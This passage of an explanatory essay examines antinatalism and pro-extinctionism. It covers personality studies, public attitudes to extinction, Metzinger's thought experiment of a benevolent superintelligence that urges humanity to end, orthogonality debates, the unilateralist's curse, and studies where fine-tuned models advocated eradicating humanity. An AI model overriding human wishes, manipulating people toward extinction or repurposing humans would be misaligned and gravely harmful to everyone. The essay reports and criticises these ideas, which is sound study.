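Agreement with the four antinatalist statements correlated at .62 with psychopathy, .54 with depression, .49 with Machiavellianism and .29 with narcissism, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Psychopathy statistically accounts for about 39% of the variation in agreement, which is a very strong result for a study of personality and moral opinion.

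Schönegger found no sign that people who dislike risk find antinatalism more convincing, even though Benatar argues that parents gamble with someone else's life. He also found that people who agreed with antinatalism were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several others in imaginary dilemmas (.40). Most antinatalist philosophers forbid that kind of trade, so members of the public who like their conclusion may not share their reasons.

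Two months later, Schönegger gave the survey again to 99 of the same people. The correlations with psychopathy (.50) and Machiavellianism (.47) remained, but the one with narcissism disappeared. People had not become more antinatalist after the pandemic began, and their agreement that humans do too much harm to go on having children fell from 2.93 to 2.44. Because they had all taken the first survey, the follow-up could not show whether the results would hold for anyone else.

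Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2022), in *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs*, tested that with 448 new American participants and the same four statements. They also divided each dark trait into parts, because a confident person and a cruel one can both score high on a single measure of psychopathy. The most hostile part of each trait correlated with the statements as follows:

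| | Asymmetry argument | Only the living suffer | Humans do harm | Miserable child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile narcissism** | .45 | .48 | .34 | .04 |
| **Psychopathic meanness** | .37 | .41 | .26 | .05 |
| **Hostile Machiavellianism** | .38 | .45 | .32 | .13 |

Hostile people were more likely to agree that having children is always wrong, but hardly more likely to agree that it is wrong when the child will be miserable. Meehan and colleagues suggest that the view about miserable children is more socially acceptable, and their participants agreed with it on average (3.73). People who saw the world as dull and ugly also agreed more with all four statements, and this bleak view accounted for part of the link between hostility and antinatalism.

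### Do antinatalists lack empathy?

Schönegger warned in PsyPost's *Dark triad personality traits are more common* that he had studied only members of the public and had not used a tested measure of antinatalism. He then helped develop one. *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* describes how the researchers cut 22 statements to five, using four samples totaling 1,088 people. All five statements say that having children is wrong or harmful in general, not just in bad circumstances.

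The researchers also gave other questionnaires to one of these samples, which had 297 people. Antinatalism correlated at only −.08 with affective empathy, the tendency to feel what other people feel. In a sample of that size, a simple test could not distinguish this correlation from zero, although it was significant in the researchers' more complex model. Antinatalism had no clear relationship with cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel (.03). It correlated at −.20 with satisfaction with life, −.36 with economic conservatism and −.43 with social conservatism. Socially conservative views, such as support for traditional family values, were therefore a much better predictor of antinatalism than empathy was.

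Antinatalism could have a strong link to psychopathy and almost none to empathy because psychopathy includes more than a lack of empathy. Meehan and colleagues found that impulsive and mistrustful people agreed about as much as callous people did that having children is wrong because only the living suffer. Someone who is very angry at the world and willing to say that nobody should have been born may not be unusually cold towards a friend in pain. The researchers who developed the short scale did not measure psychopathy or depression in these samples, so their results do not contradict the earlier ones.

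Careless answers may also have inflated Schönegger's correlations. A person who ticks "agree" to every item to collect 30 cents will appear both psychopathic and antinatalist. When Schönegger put the 82 excluded people back into his analysis, the correlation with narcissism rose from .29 to .47, as we would expect if careless answers were inflating it. Some inattentive people probably remained among the 194. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because Meehan and colleagues removed 56 careless or unusual respondents and still found clear correlations.

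A correlation near zero could also hide two kinds of antinatalist. Suppose ten people agree with antinatalism because they can't bear the thought of a child suffering, and another ten because they despise humanity. The first group would score high on empathy and the second low, so the average would look ordinary. Meehan and colleagues accept that great concern for others might also lead people to antinatalism, and they ask researchers to look for this.

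### Committed antinatalists and philosophers

These correlations come mostly from people who reject antinatalism, so they mainly show what sort of person rejects it less firmly. A participant who is unsure whether having children is wrong counts as more antinatalist than one who strongly disagrees, even though neither believes it is wrong.

Ninety-nine self-described antinatalists, recruited from Reddit's antinatalist forum, also completed the short scale. On average, they scored 2.8 standard deviations above the general public. If scores followed a bell curve, more than 99% of the public would score below the average antinatalist. This group did not complete the questionnaires on empathy and life satisfaction, so we don't know whether committed antinatalists are unusually cold, unusually compassionate or neither.

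Nobody appears to have published a study of the personalities of philosophers who defend antinatalism. Schönegger says that researchers should study philosophers next. A philosopher who has spent years answering objections to Benatar may have little in common with a survey respondent who read a summary of his argument for a minute and agreed with it, so we can't infer the personality traits of one from those of the other.

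### Does a link to depression discredit antinatalism?

Schönegger measured mood and opinion at the same time, so he could not tell which affected the other. Depression might make antinatalism seem more plausible, or thinking constantly about suffering might make people depressed. The average participant scored 41 on a scale from 20 to 80, and depression is typically associated with scores above 50, so much of the correlation may come from differences in ordinary low mood.

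Critics could cite the correlation between depression and antinatalist views as a reason to dismiss antinatalism, arguing that depression makes life look worse than it is. Antinatalists could reply that depressed people see life more clearly, an idea psychologists call depressive realism.

The idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser" comes from an experiment published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, watched whether a green light came on, and then estimated how much control they had over the light. When they had no control, the depressed students tended to realise this, while the others thought they had some. Other researchers have cited the experiment more than 2,000 times, and many psychology students have learned the idea.

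In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 250 online workers and 134 students. Each person played 40 rounds, and the researchers varied how much control people really had, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. Depressed participants were no more accurate than others. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result. Participants also guessed their scores on an intelligence test, and depression made no difference to how overconfident they were.

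*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) provides stronger evidence than a single failed replication because it combined 151 samples with a total of 33,043 people. Overall, depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. If accuracy followed a bell curve, about 54% of people without depression would judge more accurately than the average depressed person. According to the press release, Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study*, a depressive mood may encourage sound judgement, but that is true only of certain tasks.

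Depressed people tended to do better on complex tasks and when judging themselves or their own control over events. They tended to do worse on simple tasks, when judging things other than themselves, and when social information was ambiguous. People with severe depression were also more likely to have distorted judgement. This pattern is awkward for antinatalists who appeal to depressive realism, because antinatalism is a claim about everyone's life. Even if depressed people judge their own lives accurately, they seem to have no advantage in judging other people.

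None of these tasks closely resembles deciding whether life is worth starting. An experimenter knows whether the button controls the light, but nobody has a known correct answer against which to check judgements about the value of a life. Schönegger also makes this point, and tentatively favours the view that depressed people are less well placed to judge antinatalism.

How much mood matters depends on the argument. Benatar's claim that most lives are very bad relies on judgements about how life feels, and a depressed person's sense that pleasure is rare could come from the depression. Shiffrin's argument about consent would be just as strong if everyone who believed it were miserable, because its steps can be checked without relying on how anyone feels. A critic who thinks depression has led someone to accept a bad argument still has to find the faulty step.

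Cheerful people's judgements need the same scrutiny. A review that Schönegger cites found that depressed and non-depressed people both tended to be too positive, though depressed people less so. If Thomas Metzinger is right that evolution gave us an existence bias, cheerfulness may make it worse.

### How the public judges human extinction

Antinatalists don't necessarily favor human extinction, so researchers have to ask about it separately. Schubert, Caviola and Faber did so in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), which reports studies with 2,507 participants. In the first study, 143 of 183 Americans (78%) called human extinction bad. We can't tell how many of the other 40 would welcome it and how many thought it didn't matter. Some pro-extinctionists might also have answered "bad" because they were thinking of the deaths it would involve.

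People who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse (.51), and so did people who were more optimistic in general (.32). The public therefore seems to reason partly as Parfit did, by asking what the future would have contained.

Schubert and colleagues then put a version of Parfit's question to larger groups. They described no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse. Someone who thinks the step from 80% to 100% is worse than the step from 0% to 80% holds a further-loss view. The researchers gave different groups different versions of the question. The percentages below are the shares who chose the step to extinction:

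| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| **People die, with no further information** | 23% | 19% |
| **Zebras die instead of people** | 44% | 35% |
| **People become sterile instead of dying** | 47% | 29% |
| **A reminder to consider the long term** | 50% | 39% |
| **Survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future** | 77% | 67% |

When people picture billions of deaths, most treat extinction as only a little worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. More of them see humanity's absence as a loss in itself when nobody is killed or when they think about the distant future. In the sterilisation version, humanity dies out without anyone being killed, and almost half of the British participants still thought the last step, to extinction, was the worst.

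*The psychology of existential risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), a summary by one of the researchers, concludes that the public's views may be rather unstable, since a few extra words can change so many answers. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, found more stable opinions in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction but saw it as one important problem among several. Americans typically put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and people thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention became the top priority. Giving them reasons to rank it higher had little effect. Both findings can be true, because people can be unsure exactly why extinction is bad and still have settled opinions about how much to spend on preventing it.

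People also seem to care about how long humanity lasts, not only how many people live good lives. In one study from Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, participants preferred a small population that lasted a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner. An equivalence theorist would see no reason to prefer either if everyone in both lived equally well and neither ended painfully.

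These researchers were studying why people want to prevent extinction, so they learned little about people who don't. In the British sample, 44 of the 257 people who received the basic version did not give the expected ranking, and the researchers did not ask them the next question. Some had probably misread it. Others may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a few to survive in the ruins. In May 2025, Oregon Research Institute began *The End of the World*, a project that starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. Until researchers ask people directly whether they hold such views, nobody can say how common pro-extinctionism is.

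### Are more able people less likely to agree?

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Schubert and colleagues, who also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check their first thought. Each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who score high on this test tend to do well on intelligence tests too.

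People with higher scores were slightly more likely to say that the step to extinction was the worst, in both the British and the American samples. The paper gives odds ratios of 1.6 and 1.2. The first is probably a misprint for 1.16, which fits the coefficient printed beside it (*e*^0.15 ≈ 1.16). If the odds ratio of 1.2 refers to one more correct answer, that answer would raise a 25% chance of choosing the step to extinction to about 29%.

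These studies did not test whether careful thinkers reject pro-extinctionism. Only people who had already ranked extinction as the worst outcome answered the question, so the result would not have included a careful thinker who preferred extinction. Most people who didn't choose the last step were not pro-extinctionists. They agreed that extinction was the worst outcome but thought that the first 80% of deaths mattered more.

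Students at the University of Oxford, who are selected for academic ability, give another hint. Of those who answered the basic question, 37% thought the step to extinction was the worst, compared with 23% of the British public. But 34 of the 99 students who saw that version did not give the expected ranking in the first place, twice the proportion in the British public. When the researchers promised that the survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future, only 15 of 97 students did not give the expected ranking. Perhaps many of the students doubted that life after a near-extinction would be worth living. If so, able people may be more inclined to think about the long-term future, and this can make extinction look better or worse depending on what they expect.

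No published study appears to have tested whether people who score higher on intelligence tests are more or less likely to be antinatalists, efilists or supporters of human extinction. Little research has examined education either. Meehan and colleagues reported that 69% of their sample had a university degree, but not whether graduates agreed with antinatalism more or less than others did.

Schopenhauer, Hartmann and Benatar show that a person can be highly educated and still want no more people to be born. But people without much education rarely publish philosophy, so we would expect the famous pessimists to be educated whether or not education makes pessimism more likely.

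### Education and flexible thinking among violent extremists

Researchers know more about the education of people who commit political violence. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog collected biographies of Islamist militants for their book *Engineers of Jihad* (2016). Militants from Muslim countries were much more likely than their compatriots to have attended university. Of those whose subject is known, about 45% had studied engineering, a far higher share than among all graduates in those countries.

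Gambetta and Hertog offer two explanations. Many of these men had worked hard for a degree and then could not find suitable jobs in stagnant economies. Engineering may also attract more people who like order and clear answers, which would make a strict ideology appealing to them. Far-left groups had few engineers and many members who had studied the humanities or social sciences, so different kinds of education seem to go with different kinds of extremism.

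This is good evidence that a degree, even in a demanding technical subject, doesn't reliably protect people from violent beliefs. The scientists who joined Aum Shinrikyo are further evidence. But Islamist militants want their own community to triumph, not humanity to end. Their ideology offers followers victory and a place in paradise, which efilism doesn't, so efilism may attract different people.

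The psychologist Leor Zmigrod studies how people think rather than what they have learned. In one of her tests, people sort cards by a rule they have to work out, such as matching colours. The rule then changes without warning. Flexible people soon notice and find the new rule, while inflexible people keep using the old one. In a 2019 paper on 1,047 people in Britain and the United States, Zmigrod and her colleagues found that less flexible people were more willing to endorse violence to protect their nation, and that people who endorsed such violence were more willing to die for their nation.

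This has no obvious implication for people who want humanity to end. An efilist who applies one principle to every case, and won't reconsider it even when it implies that everyone should be killed, looks inflexible. But someone who gives up the nearly universal belief that having children is good, because an argument seems to refute it, may be more flexible than most. A person could also be flexible when first accepting the argument and become rigid later. Researchers could begin to find out by giving the card test and the five-statement antinatalism scale to the same people, but nobody appears to have done so.

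## Would a better reasoner be more or less likely to conclude that humanity should end?

Nobody has tested whether better reasoners are less inclined to want human extinction, so the next best method is to examine the arguments for it and ask what better reasoning would change. A better reasoner here is someone more skilled at getting facts right, spotting bad inferences and working out consequences.

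Most arguments for ending humanity have five steps:

1. **A value premise.** Some standard decides how good a world is, for example that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.
2. **An estimate of how life goes.** Human life comes out badly by that standard.
3. **A dismissal of contrary testimony.** Most people say they are glad to be alive, so they must be biased.
4. **A move from value to action.** The world would be better without us, so someone should bring that about.
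5. **A choice of means.** People should stop having children, for example, or someone should sterilise or kill them.

Benatar's asymmetry argument doesn't depend on how good most lives are. Shiller doesn't have to claim that happy people are deluded, because he thinks machines could live even better lives.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose someone is 80% sure of the value premise, and 80% sure of each of the four later steps if the ones before it are right. The chance that all five steps hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that the first three hold is 51%. A person who finds every step quite convincing should therefore think it only slightly more likely than not that the world would be better without us, and should think the full case for action probably fails. With 95% confidence in each step, the chance that the whole argument works would be 77%, and with 60% it would be 8%.

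People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely claims are all true, so a reasoner who keeps track of the doubt about each claim will usually end up less confident in the conclusion than a careless one. But a better reasoner might also find good evidence for one of the claims and become more confident in it.

The multiplication works only if each 80% is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right. If someone is 80% sure of each step considered separately, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how the steps are related.

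A pro-extinctionist might reply that there are several arguments and only one has to work. If three independent arguments each had a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one did would be 70%. But these arguments aren't independent. They all have to get from a claim about value to a conclusion about what to do, and some contradict each other. Les Knight and the efilists, for example, disagree about the value of wild nature.

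The same arithmetic counts against long arguments for keeping humanity going, but only extinction would leave no one to reconsider.

### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a mind that goes through the whole argument in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). He imagines a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every field, including moral reasoning. It is altruistic and respects our values, so its designers have made no mistake. It reasons roughly as follows:

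1. Humans want all sentient beings to be happy.
2. Living creatures suffer more than they realise, and hardly any of them has a life in which the good outweighs the bad, or even equals it.
3. Suffering is not the mirror image of happiness. It brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, which is why people think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier.
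4. Minimising suffering is therefore an even higher human value than happiness, although humans haven't noticed this.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing, so non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
6. Humans can't accept this because of their existence bias, an evolved drive to prolong their lives at almost any cost.

The AI then "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger doesn't say exactly what it would do, but he imagines it gently trying to persuade people to end humanity peacefully. He predicts that people would declare war on it.

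Metzinger stresses that the scenario is not a prediction, and he gives it no probability. He wants to show that an AI could conceivably become antinatalist out of compassion and knowledge, without any fault in its programming. He succeeds, but the scenario could be coherent and still very unlikely.

The AI's argument that we should minimise suffering because it is urgent is weak. A doctor treats the most badly injured patient first, but that doesn't mean the other patients' health matters less in total, let alone that it would be better to have no patients. To reach its conclusion, the AI needs the stronger claim that happiness cannot make up for suffering, or that there is too little happiness to do so.

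Metzinger also says that his premise about how much creatures suffer "might be false", and that we could perhaps make it false. Meditation, new drugs or brain technology might make human lives worth living. In his Scenario 2, the AI redesigns our brains so that our lives contain more good than bad, or frees us from the cycle of pleasure and pain. He adds that wild animals would still suffer, and doubts that even a superintelligence could help them.

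Lukas Gloor, who has written for a research group concerned with reducing suffering, answered Metzinger in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. He thinks there are many reasons to put reducing suffering above creating happiness, and that the idea of existence bias has merit. But he objects that Metzinger's AI considers only how people feel and ignores their goals and what gives their lives meaning.

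Gloor's main objection is that no single correct method exists for teaching an AI to do ethics. For example, a woman in chronic pain might want to live long enough to finish a novel. An AI that counts only feelings might conclude that her life is bad for her. An AI that infers her values from her choices would conclude that she values her life, and could never find that she was biased. A third AI might ask what she would want if she were calmer and better informed, but there are many ways to imagine that version of her. Gloor describes the problem as "garbage in, garbage out". Even if all three AIs were equally intelligent and knew the same facts, their builders would have decided much of the answer in advance.

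Gloor would take the AI's conclusion more seriously if it could persuade people by honest argument that it understood their values better than they did. If it could not, they would have to choose between trusting the way they had built it and trusting their own rejection of the result. He asks whether we would rule out Metzinger's outcome from the start, which would mean treating our wish to exist as something no argument could correct. A less drastic option would be to let the AI argue for any conclusion but give it no power to act on that conclusion without people's agreement.

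Metzinger assumes that everyone knows the AI is a moral authority. Real people would have to judge this for themselves, and they may judge it badly. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants. In some, people rated an AI before and after reading about a breakthrough that had made it much more intelligent. They rated it as more moral afterward, though they had learned nothing new about its values. They also rated it as more dangerous, so they didn't just see it more favorably in every way. Still, if a very intelligent AI recommended extinction, its intelligence alone might lead some people to trust its ethics.

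### Does ability improve what we value?

Gloor's three AIs reason equally well but value different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant AI could devote itself to counting grains of sand. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end.

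If Bostrom is right, a more capable reasoner won't necessarily have better values. Suppose two equally capable AIs agree on every fact about human life, but one counts only suffering and the other also counts happiness. The one that counts only suffering may prefer an empty world, and making it more intelligent would make it better at bringing that about without changing its preference.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon object that this is too narrow an idea of intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize that this was a waste of a life. An AI that far exceeded humans in every field should be even better at such reflection, so it might also realize that a goal such as emptying the world was a mistake.

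The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that an agent needs a standard for comparing goals, and that its current goal is that standard. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would produce more paperclips. It usually wouldn't, so the AI would keep its goal. By the same reasoning, an AI that cared only about reducing suffering would judge whether to start valuing joy by whether doing so would reduce suffering.

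The philosopher Leonard Dung adds in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A person could write excellent ethics papers and have no wish to behave well. He also points to AI systems that learned to play video games for points. Some became very good at the useless task of moving in circles to collect points forever. But Dung allows that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI systems and connected in humans. Müller and Cannon's argument may therefore be right about human philosophers even if it fails for machines.

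It is also easy to infer too much from the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that even if an able mind could have bad goals, it doesn't follow that it probably will. Bostrom's thesis removes one reason for confidence that clever agents won't want humanity to end, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

If an AI's values don't come from its reasoning ability, one likely source is its builders. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that a large fraction of the people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean that way, and that some might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. An AI that picked up this outlook from them might defend it very well, but it wouldn't have reached it through superior reasoning.

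### Would good reasoners converge on the moral truth?

Some philosophers hope that good reasoners will reach the same moral views because those views are true. According to Häggström, this would require that objective moral truths exist, that sufficiently intelligent agents can learn them, and that agents who know them are moved to act on them.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of ethics leaned towards believing in objective moral truth, and 41% towards believing that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks the real share is lower, because people who believe in objective moral truth are more likely to deny that moral judgements must motivate. Even philosophers who hold both beliefs need not expect an intelligent AI to be good. Many would say that an AI that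 called killing wrong and then killed everyone had never made a sincere moral judgement.

Even if all three conditions hold, whether this protects humanity depends on what the moral truth is. If killing people is always wrong, good reasoners will refuse to do it. But Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a universe in which the best outcome is the one with the most total pleasure. An AI that knew this would have reason to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are much less efficient than that, so the AI would turn our atoms into hedonium too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) similarly warns that a powerful utilitarian AI might decide that humans take up too much space and energy.

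Dung remarks that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. But this applies only if the AI is right, and people who couldn't check its reasoning would be unable to tell a moral discovery from an error.

Further thought might also make good reasoners disagree more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares people to walkers who set off from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction can leave them far apart. People with different moral theories agree today partly because they all want things like health, which is useful for almost any purpose. With more advanced technology, someone who values only pleasure might want minds in constant bliss, while someone who values the satisfaction of preferences would want minds with projects to complete.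 Superintelligent advisers could correct each person's factual mistakes without making them agree.

If that is right, better reasoning could make people more opposed to human extinction on average while also increasing the number who favour it.

Ability also helps people defend what they already want to believe. In a summary of his article, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazism. This is some evidence that ability and moral judgement go together. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were committed Nazis who used their scientific standing to attack "Jewish physics".

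Rationalisation can support either side. Most people want humanity to continue, so most clever people would use their skill to explain away the case for extinction. Someone already in despair could use the same skill to explain away everyone else's happiness. We should therefore be wary of treating an ingenious argument as evidence that its author was looking for the truth.

### Is the wish to go on living a bias?

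Evidence can improve the estimate of how life goes more than it can improve the value premise. A better reasoner could ask people how they feel at random moments, instead of relying on their memories, and could learn much more about which animals feel pain. Metzinger wonders what would follow if his hypothetical AI discovered that evolution increases both happiness and suffering, but suffering faster. That discovery would strengthen the case for ending life and the opposite discovery would weaken it, but we can't know in advance which one better evidence would support.

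The AI also has to explain why people disagree with it, and Metzinger's answer is existence bias. But wanting to live is different from thinking that life is good. A prisoner might fight to survive years of torture and still describe every day of it as terrible. Existence bias would explain why the prisoner fights to survive, but not why other people describe their ordinary lives as happy. To explain that, Metzinger needs some further kind of self-deception.

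A wish to survive isn't always a bias. Bostrom argues that even an AI with no evolved fear of death would usually have a reason to keep existing, because it could then go on pursuing its goals. People have goals too, and it isn't irrational to want to live long enough to finish a novel or see your children grow up. Metzinger may be right that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, but it might seldom see such reasons while it still had goals to pursue.

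Evolution may also have made us too gloomy. An animal that ignores a wound may die, but one that ignores a pleasant meal can usually find another, so natural selection would favour animals that give more attention to pain than to pleasure. People do tend to give bad events more weight than equally good ones, which psychologists call negativity bias. Low mood can make life look worse still.

This is a problem for Metzinger's AI, which relies on the felt urgency of suffering to conclude that minimising suffering is our highest value. If having evolved is a reason to distrust our wish to live, it is also a reason to distrust that urgency. Metzinger could reply that we know directly that pain is bad because we feel it, but we know that pleasure is good in the same way.

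Suppose an average person rates their life at +10, where 0 means no better than nothing. If rosy memory has added 15 points, the true figure is −5. If negativity bias has also taken away 10, the true figure is +5. Whether the true figure is positive depends on the size of both errors, so correcting in only one direction, as Hartmann did, isn't enough. A better reasoner would try to measure both, and would hesitate to discard people's own reports, which are most of the evidence anyone has about how human lives feel.

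Metzinger denies that there are any moral facts, which makes it harder for him to dismiss the wish to live. He says the AI works only with our desires, preferences and interests and tries to make them consistent. That wish is among the strongest and most widely shared of our desires. The AI could call it a mistake if it conflicted with something people cared about more, but many people who understand pain and death well still want to live.

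### From judgement to action

A reasoner who accepts everything so far has concluded only that a world without us would be better. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes an AI that could believe some population of happier beings would be more valuable than any human population, yet never act on that belief because it has an absolute duty not to cause human extinction.

The article compares such a duty with teaching the AI something false so that it behaves well. Developers might persuade an AI that no other being could have a life as valuable as a human's. A capable AI would draw conclusions from this falsehood, perhaps including that animal suffering hardly matters, and a more capable one would spread the error further. A duty avoids this problem because the AI can keep its accurate beliefs without turning them into a plan.

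But a duty protects people only if the agent accepts it. Better reasoning could help an agent see why it should respect other people's choices, or find a clever exception. Here too, much depends on what the agent valued at the start.

An able agent also has a reason to wait, because it can expect to learn much more about ethics and consciousness before making an irreversible decision. Another 50 years of suffering would be terrible, as a strict negative utilitarian would point out, but the agent might learn in that time that ending life would be a mistake.

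### When one mistaken agent is enough

Even if nearly all good reasoners refuse to act, one exception could be enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases in which several well-meaning agents could each take a step that affects everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm, did so in 1859, and they multiplied into a national pest.

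If each of *N* independent agents has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten agents it is about 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The agent who acts is the one who has most overestimated the benefits, which can happen even if no agent is selfish or biased.

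These figures show what could happen if many agents had the power to end humanity. They aren't a forecast, because hardly anyone has that power. Greater ability would help if it made errors rarer. If each agent's chance of error fell to 0.1%, the risk from 100 agents would fall to about 10%. But if the number of agents then rose to 1,000, the risk would return to 63%.

The formula also assumes that agents make their mistakes independently. If one of a hundred identical copies of an AI with the same information made a mistake, the others would probably make it too. If the chance of that mistake was 1%, the risk that at least one copy would act would also be only 1%, but in that case all 100 would act and none would object.

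Bostrom and colleagues show that a rational agent can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. The agent should imagine that its decision matters because everyone else has declined to act, and ask what the others may have noticed. In one of their models, the typical error in an agent's estimate is 1 unit. A lone agent should act if it estimates the benefit to be above 0. With two agents, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

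This is a reason for better reasoners to be more cautious, but only if they treat disagreement as evidence. An efilist who has dismissed everyone else's love of life as a bias won't learn anything from their refusal. Wrongly dismissing this testimony therefore also removes a safeguard against acting on other errors.

In an earlier version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, "comply in action, defy in thought". An antinatalist who follows it can keep publishing arguments against having children but leaves the decision to other people. A critical forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. People who acted against the group have sometimes done a lot of good. But when they were wrong, others could usually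 limit the damage or learn from it, which would be impossible after human extinction.

Voluntary extinction has the opposite structure, because a few couples could prevent it. If 100 couples each had a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would again be 63%. Bostrom and colleagues would count this as another form of the curse if extinction were for the best. But wrongly having a child is a less serious mistake than wrongly causing extinction, because it leaves the next generation free to decide again.

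### Ending suffering without ending those who suffer

Moynihan's objection to Hartmann, that we could remove the causes of suffering instead of the sufferers, gets stronger as ability grows. Suppose the pessimists are right about life today, and the average person has 10 units of happiness and 12 of suffering. Suppose also that a very able agent could repair human lives so that they contained 10 units of happiness and only 1 of suffering. The value of each world per person would then be:

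| What counts | Today's world | Empty world | Repaired world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happiness and suffering equally** | −2 | 0 | 9 |
| **Suffering three times as much** | −26 | 0 | 7 |
| **Only suffering** | −12 | 0 | −1 |

An agent who can only choose between today's world and an empty one will prefer the empty one on all three standards, but an agent who can also repair lives will do so only if suffering is all that counts.

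Greater ability would weaken the case for extinction for most pessimists, but strengthen it for people who want to replace humanity with something better. An agent has no reason to clear space for happy machines it can't build, but if it could make hedonium, it might see every human as a waste of materials. Häggström describes a compromise, suggested by Bostrom, in which humans and animals would keep the Milky Way and hedonium would fill the rest of the accessible universe. This would set aside only about one galaxy in 100 billion. It could satisfy almost anyone except a strict maximiser, as could leaving a few small human communities beside Shiller's artificial creatures.

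Greater ability also removes some practical reasons for restraint. The risk that a failed attempt would increase suffering should deter a negative utilitarian who would probably fail, but not one who could end humanity quickly and painlessly.

Gloor thinks people who put suffering first should instead work for a future that wins the broadest possible support, contains comparatively little suffering and has safeguards in case something goes wrong. He thinks the need for broad support probably rules out universal antinatalism, but Metzinger's Scenario 2 could satisfy it. He would even let people keep some suffering they value, such as the fear and sore muscles of rock climbing. This is sensible advice for human campaigners, but an agent as powerful as Smart's ruler would need a reason other than the benefits of cooperation to follow it.

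## Do today's AI models reach anti-human conclusions?

Some AI models have told researchers that humans should be enslaved or wiped out. The best-known cases come from experiments in which the researchers had trained a model on bad examples of something unrelated, such as computer code. Such a statement differs from a conclusion that a model reaches by reasoning about suffering or value, as Metzinger's imaginary superintelligence does. A model can call for the end of humanity without giving any reason, so the call alone is not evidence that a good reason exists.

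These systems are large language models. They first learn to predict text from a huge body of human writing, a stage called pre-training. Developers then train them further to be helpful and avoid causing harm.

### Hostile statements after narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for programming help with insecure code and did not mention the flaw. The examples had nothing to do with how AIs should treat people, yet the trained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions on other subjects. The original model did not give harmful answers to these questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the harmful answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or advocated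 eradicating humanity.

Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a class, even though the code was the same. The effect therefore seems to have depended on both the code and what the exchange implied about the assistant's intentions.

OpenAI researchers produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

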